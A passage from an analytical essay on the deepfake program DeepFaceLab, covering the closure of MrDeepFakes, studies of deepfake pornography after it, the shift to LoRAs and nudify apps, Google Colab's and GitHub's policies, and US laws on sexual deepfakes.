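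A spokesperson added that Metaphysic did not endorse any site that used such software for harm. The company gave conflicting accounts of Umé's role. Graham said Umé had tested the program for its developers, but the spokesperson later denied it. Motherboard found no evidence that Umé had ever made pornography.

Graham is right that a credit isn't an endorsement. But his own head of policy, Henry Ajder, called it "abhorrent" that the person behind DeepFaceLab associated the program with such sites.

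### After MrDeepFakes closed

MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025. According to a notice on the site, quoted in 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, it closed because of the permanent loss of "a critical service provider" and of data, and would not return. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish real or synthetic intimate images of people without their consent. The timing suggests a connection, but nobody has confirmed one.

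Did the closure reduce the amount of deepfake pornography? Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, followed three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the researchers kept the names of the other two secret. They estimated how busy each deepfake section would have been without the new law and the closure, using a method called synthetic control. It takes a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same forum, with the weights chosen so that the mix matches the deepfake section's activity before the events. The estimated effect in week t is then

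gap = Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + …]

where Y is activity in the deepfake section, each X is activity in another section, and the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. To see how unusual a gap was, the researchers repeated the calculation as if each of the other sections had been the affected one. The p-value is the share of all these results that were at least as extreme as the real one.

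| Forum and section | What was counted | Average weekly gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.04 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.04 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.02 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.02 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.54 |
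| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.17 |

The lowest possible p-value for 4chan was 0.10, because there were only ten sections to compare. The researchers read 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section and classified 86.1% as requests for synthetic sexual images of real people. Most of the targets seemed to be private individuals, such as classmates, coworkers and wives.

These results are good evidence that demand survived the closure, but weaker evidence that the closure pushed people to the other forums. Activity on Website A began to outpace the comparison sections in mid-March, weeks before either event. Those sections also held other kinds of pornography, so a general boom in AI-generated images could have produced similar gaps. The study counts posts, so it doesn't show what software people used.

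Prosecutors have since acted against other sites. On 14 September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced in *Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites* (2026) that it had seized the domains of 12 sites with sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people. The case began when one woman complained about finding images of herself, Lane (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*. Most of the people shown were public figures. District Attorney Alvin Bragg acknowledged that many similar sites were still running, and his office had charged nobody. He would not say whether charges would follow, only that the investigation was continuing, according to Greig (2026) in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*. None of these accounts names the software used to make the images.

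### The move to LoRAs and nudify apps

The newer tools mostly don't swap faces. A diffusion model generates a picture from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. A LoRA is a small add-on file that adapts such a model, for example to one person's likeness. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures of that person, whereas MrDeepFakes' moderators asked for thousands. Once someone shares the file, others can use it to make as many new images as they like.

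This shift had barely reached MrDeepFakes in late 2023, when its section for Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, held 1% of the forum's threads. It was well under way elsewhere. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models of real people, most of them on Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of more than 2,000 models examined closely, 96% targeted women, a figure unrelated to the 96% from 2019.

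Civitai also let users offer rewards for content they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 321 such requests for deepfakes of real people, 289 of them targeting women. Only 24 were openly sexual, but that figure may understate sexual use, since a person who receives a model of someone's face can use it for other images later. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025.

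The most recent large study is *It Takes a Forum* (2026), by Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues. It covers 282,154 comments from a long-running 4chan thread devoted to sexual deepfakes and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. On 4chan, 13,834 comments mentioned LoRAs and 10,009 mentioned image-generating models. Guides shared in the thread led to 156 LoRAs of 141 female celebrities. On Reddit, 3,683 posts and comments were about 54 commercial nudify apps, many with links that earned the poster free credits.

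DeepFaceLab does not appear in the paper, but its absence is weak evidence of decline because the researchers withheld the names of many tools to avoid advertising them. On Reddit they searched only for commercial nudify apps, so a free face-swap program would not have shown up. The 4chan thread they studied centred on generating images, whereas DeepFaceLab's speciality is video. Some people may well still use it to make sexual deepfake videos, but no study since Han and colleagues' has looked at which programs people use for this.

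## What have platforms done, and should such tools be hosted?

Two large platforms have acted against DeepFaceLab. In 2022, Google stopped people from training deepfakes on its Colab service. In 2024, GitHub banned projects that encourage nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent, and told iperov to remove his links to MrDeepFakes. The links are gone, but GitHub still hosts the code. This is reasonable because the strongest objections to hosting DeepFaceLab concern the site it sent users to more than what the code can do.

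### Google's ban on Colab

Colab lets people run code from a browser on Google's computers, partly for free. This was useful to deepfake makers because training needs an expensive graphics card. Chervoniy's offshoot, DFL-Colab, let people without one use DeepFaceLab. In 2022 Google added "creating deepfakes" to Colab's disallowed activities without announcing the change. According to Vice's *Google Bans Deepfakes from Its Machine Learning Platform*, this apparently happened shortly after Motherboard published its investigation into DeepFaceLab's ties to MrDeepFakes.

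A Google spokesperson told Vice that the company had acted after "regular reviews of abusive patterns" and hoped eventually to tell abusive deepfakes from benign ones. Matt Tora, a co-developer of Faceswap, suggested in The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* that Google instead wanted to keep its machines free for AI researchers, which he called "understandable". A subheading in the article credits this view to a "FaceLab developer", so readers could easily mistake it for iperov's.

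Colab's later rules count against Tora's explanation. By April 2024, its *Frequently Asked Questions* had two lists of forbidden activities. One applied only to free users and included heavy computing jobs such as training chess programs. The other applied to everyone using machines that Google manages, including paying customers, and included deepfakes, password cracking and denial-of-service attacks. If Google had only wanted to save free computing time, it could have put deepfakes on the first list. But the second list also included cryptocurrency mining, so cost may have played some part.

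The ban affected DeepFaceLab more than Faceswap. Users told The Decoder that running DeepFaceLab on Colab triggered a warning, while running Faceswap did not at that point. The Decoder called Colab arguably the best way to train deepfakes for free, but didn't expect the ban to hold the technology back, because other companies rent out powerful graphics cards fairly cheaply.

### GitHub's rule and its critics

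Microsoft's GitHub proposed its own rule in April 2024. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* would bar tools built to make NCII or disinformation, and any project that might "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of synthetic media for either. The company cited that year's elections, several high-profile cases of sexual deepfakes and many proposed laws. It took comments until 20 May and put the rule into force the next day with the wording unchanged.

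Under this rule, a project's purpose matters much more than what its code can do. GitHub borrowed the approach from its malware policy. Security researchers may publish code that breaks into computers so that others can study it, but nobody may use the site to run an attack. In the public discussion, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, GitHub staff said they look at a project's context and its description of its intended use. Stable Diffusion can make sexual deepfakes, but GitHub allows it as a general-purpose tool.

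Many commenters disliked this rule. One said it would be largely ineffective because Stable Diffusion is a very common way to make deepfakes. Another asked how often people would have to misuse a tool before the rule applied, and pointed out that a project could describe itself as something else, as online shops do when they sell sex toys as massage wands. A third complained that GitHub had refused to act against video game cheating software, which the commenter said had no good use. GitHub replied that the rule would still "significantly limit the availability of tools configured for harm" to a mass audience.

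### The exchange with iperov

iperov joined the discussion to say that GitHub would remove DeepFaceLab's repository "in 3 days", although it had no working direct links to intimate content. He would have to find another host. He added that he had spent several years on a new face-replacement method and had meant to publish it, but would now give it only to "VIP customers".

GitHub's staff replied that they did not want to drive out this kind of research. They said they had contacted him in advance because they hoped he would keep the project public with a few changes, and that he could have more time. They expected projects in general to stop linking to sites that promote and distribute NCII.

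After the rule took effect, iperov reported that GitHub's support team had told him to remove the links to MrDeepFakes. He objected that the links led only to the forum, and wrote that "the witch hunt has already begun." He also argued that even Photoshop fell under the new wording and that GitHub could remove the repository a year later under some other policy.

His point about the forum is weak, since members used it to commission sexual deepfakes and to help each other make them. His objection to the wording is stronger, because "suggest in any way" is very broad and developers have to trust GitHub's staff to apply it narrowly. But the comparison with Photoshop fails the test that the staff described, because the project sent users to a deepfake pornography site for its manual, which Adobe doesn't do.

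GitHub could not delete the links itself. Tucker, Coogan and Pace (2024), in *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform*, explain that its moderators cannot edit a file or remove a line from someone's project, partly because a change could break software that other people rely on. They can only act on the whole repository. Short of disabling it, they can stop recommending it, make visitors log in, or put a warning page in front of it.

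### Did GitHub remove DeepFaceLab?

*VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, by the American campaign group the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), names DeepFaceLab among several repositories that GitHub removed. It gives no date for the removal, and the same sentence repeats the unsupported claim that DeepFaceLab's code made 95% of all deepfakes. NCOSE had put GitHub on its "Dirty Dozen List" of companies two years in a row, and it credits that campaign for the new rule. Tucker and colleagues confirm that GitHub took some projects down and gave other developers a chance to make changes, but they don't name the projects.

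Any removal was not permanent. The table shows the repository's stars, which are bookmarks that users add to projects they like, and its forks.

| Date | Source | Stars | Forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Ecosyste.ms | 46,283 | 10,383 |
| By April 2025 | Ding and Suresh | about 17,200 | not given |
| November 2026 | iperov's GitHub profile | about 19,300 | 971 |

The July 2024 entry dates from more than seven weeks after the rule took effect, so the repository still existed after the three-day deadline. Ecosyste.ms recorded it as already archived, with no change to its files since October 2023. If that is right, iperov had not yet removed the links.

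A later copy of the page, *DeepFaceLab*, has no links to MrDeepFakes and directs users to a Discord channel instead. According to a notice at the top, the owner archived the repository on 13 November 2024. Since it was already archived in July, someone must have reopened or replaced it in between. A temporary removal during those months would fit both NCOSE's report and the later page, but neither proves it happened. No source explains the sharp fall in stars and forks, so it isn't evidence of a removal or of declining interest in the program.

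GitHub had settled earlier disputes in a similar way. In a letter to GitHub, NCOSE (2024) describes the suspension of stable-diffusion-webui, a popular interface for Stable Diffusion. GitHub suspended it in late 2022 over add-on files that helped users make sexual images of people who looked like minors, and reinstated it in early 2023 after the offending links were removed. Tucker and colleagues describe a similar case involving youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos. GitHub took it down in 2020 after a complaint from the record industry, then restored it after lawyers explained how it worked and its maintainer addressed test examples that referred to copyrighted works.

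The commenter was partly right that a project can get round the rule by describing itself differently. Nothing in DeepFaceLab's case suggests that GitHub asked for any change to what the program does. But losing the links is a bigger change than a new description, because they led beginners to most of the help they needed. It is also much easier to check whether a page links to a pornographic site than to judge what its author intends. The practical effect was probably brief, because MrDeepFakes closed six months after iperov archived the repository, and the links would have stopped working anyway.

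### "Just a tool"

Chervoniy defended DeepFaceLab by saying that its developers made a tool and weren't responsible for how people used it. A commenter on GitHub asked whether we should ban kitchen knives too. This defence is mostly fair as a description of the code, since the same program produced both the fake Tom Cruise and a great deal of pornography. Ding and Suresh place DeepFaceLab in a group of technologies "developed intentionally for a single goal of generating NCII", which is hard to reconcile with its use in film and advertising. The description fits DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app, far better. Its developers trained it on pictures of women, and it couldn't undress men.

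However, the knife comparison leaves out how the makers behave. A software project also has an introductory page, a guide and a place where users get help, and DeepFaceLab's developers chose to rely on a pornographic site for much of this. Faceswap, a similar program, has a zero-tolerance policy on sexual content. Ding and Suresh rightly point out that no technical barrier enforces the policy, so anyone can still misuse the code. But the policy does mean that Faceswap's developers aren't inviting or assisting that use, and GitHub's test is designed to detect this difference.

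### Open code and deepfake detectors

iperov also argued that if platforms remove programs like his, "there will be nothing to train deepfake detectors from". GitHub accepts a milder version of this. Its proposal notes that security researchers learn a great deal from the source code of attacks, and it wants deepfake research to happen in the open for the same reason.

Researchers do use his software, as the tests of live face swaps described earlier show. But Firc and colleagues used a detector that had not been trained on DeepFaceLive video, and it still separated swapped faces from real ones fairly well. This contradicts the claim that detection depends on training with a particular program. Their study was small and tested live swaps, so it can't show that DeepFaceLab's recorded videos are equally easy to catch.

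The researchers needed a working copy to test against. Their study appeared in 2026, well over a year after iperov had last archived DeepFaceLive, so an abandoned program can still be useful for testing. This is a good reason to preserve the code, but a much weaker reason to promote it or to offer it to every visitor, since a host could ask people to log in first.

### Would removal achieve anything?

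One practical argument against removal is that it drives the work underground, as iperov warned. The best evidence for this is Reddit's ban in 2018, which pushed people who wanted technical help towards MrDeepFakes. GitHub, by contrast, asked iperov to keep the software public and cut its connection with the pornographic site. He also threatened to sell his new method privately. A paid program would be harder for researchers to examine, but it would reach far fewer people than a free one. It's unclear whether he carried out the threat. In November 2026 iperov's GitHub profile still listed two other public projects, a generator of synthetic heads and a set of image-editing tools.

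The second argument is that copies survive whatever a platform does. "Once the cat's out of the bag, it's out of the bag," Metaphysic's chief executive, Thomas Graham, told Vice. DeepFaceLab had more than 10,000 forks in July 2024, so he was right that nobody could erase it. Copies also survived when Civitai banned models of real people in 2025. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face, another host. Civitai had announced the ban in advance, which gave them time to make copies.

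Even if a ban doesn't erase a program, it can reduce its use. Fewer people will hunt for an unofficial copy and work out how to run it than will try software they find on a well-known site with a guide. Nobody has measured this effect for DeepFaceLab. It is probably smaller now than it would have been in 2020, because someone who wants a sexual deepfake today can use a nudify app, which requires no skill.

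### Hosting as support

Henry Ajder made the moral case for withholding support from DeepFaceLab. He conceded to Vice that Graham's defence of crediting the software was "true on one level", but thought people should be asking whether to deny the developer "any oxygen" that helped him perpetuate abuse, mostly of women. On this view, a host or a famous user does some harm just by lending the project respectability and an audience.

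This is a strong argument against crediting, recommending and linking to a project that sends its users to a site like MrDeepFakes, but a weaker one against an archived page that no longer does so. NCOSE exaggerates when it places GitHub at the root of nearly all sexual deepfakes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) maps 11 kinds of technology that support the making and spread of such images, including code hosting sites, search engines, app stores, advertising platforms and payment processors.

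Some of the companies that provide services to nudify websites are probably better placed to intervene than GitHub. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 such sites by the publication Indicator, which found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. A nudify site has to stay online and take payments to keep working, so the companies behind those services can disrupt it at any time, whereas GitHub cannot disable a copy of DeepFaceLab that someone has already downloaded.

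The best policy for a general face-swap program is close to the one GitHub ended up with, which is to keep the code available for study, refuse links to abusive sites, and remove projects whose makers won't comply. GitHub could reasonably have gone further and stopped recommending DeepFaceLab or put a warning in front of it. But there is little reason for GitHub to host a program built only to undress people in images.

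### What US law covers

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, the main federal law on sexual deepfakes, makes it a crime to publish such images and, since May 2026, has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a report. Ding and colleagues conclude that it regulates only the channels that distribute the images. A person who posts a pornographic face swap can therefore be prosecuted, but the Act puts no duty on the program's developer or on GitHub for hosting the code.

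State laws mostly target individuals as well. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them, from 44 states, and found only five that explicitly deal with technology companies or developers. Two of the five, in California and New York, concern the removal of images from websites. The other three, along with a law that Minnesota passed in May 2026, deal with the tools:

| State | What the law covers |
|---|---|
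| Tennessee | Knowingly making, distributing or possessing tools designed to create the prohibited material |
| Arkansas | Developers and providers of image-generation technology that someone used to make the deepfakes, if they lacked reasonable safeguards |
| Texas | People who create intimate deepfakes without consent, with an exemption for developers of publicly accessible AI software |
| Minnesota | Owners of websites, apps or programs that let users "nudify" a picture |

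Tennessee's test resembles GitHub's, and a general face-swap program would probably pass it because film-makers and satirists also use such software. Minnesota's law is aimed at nudify apps and could apply to DeepFaceLab only if putting someone's face on another person's naked body counts as nudifying a picture.

Arkansas's law is the most likely to apply to DeepFaceLab, because it is based on how people have used a technology rather than what its makers designed it for. People have used DeepFaceLab to make sexual deepfakes, and the program has no real safeguards against it. But the law would be difficult to enforce against a developer in Russia who has stopped working on the program. It's also hard to say what a reasonable safeguard would be for open-source software that runs on the user's own computer, since anyone who can edit the code can remove the safeguard.
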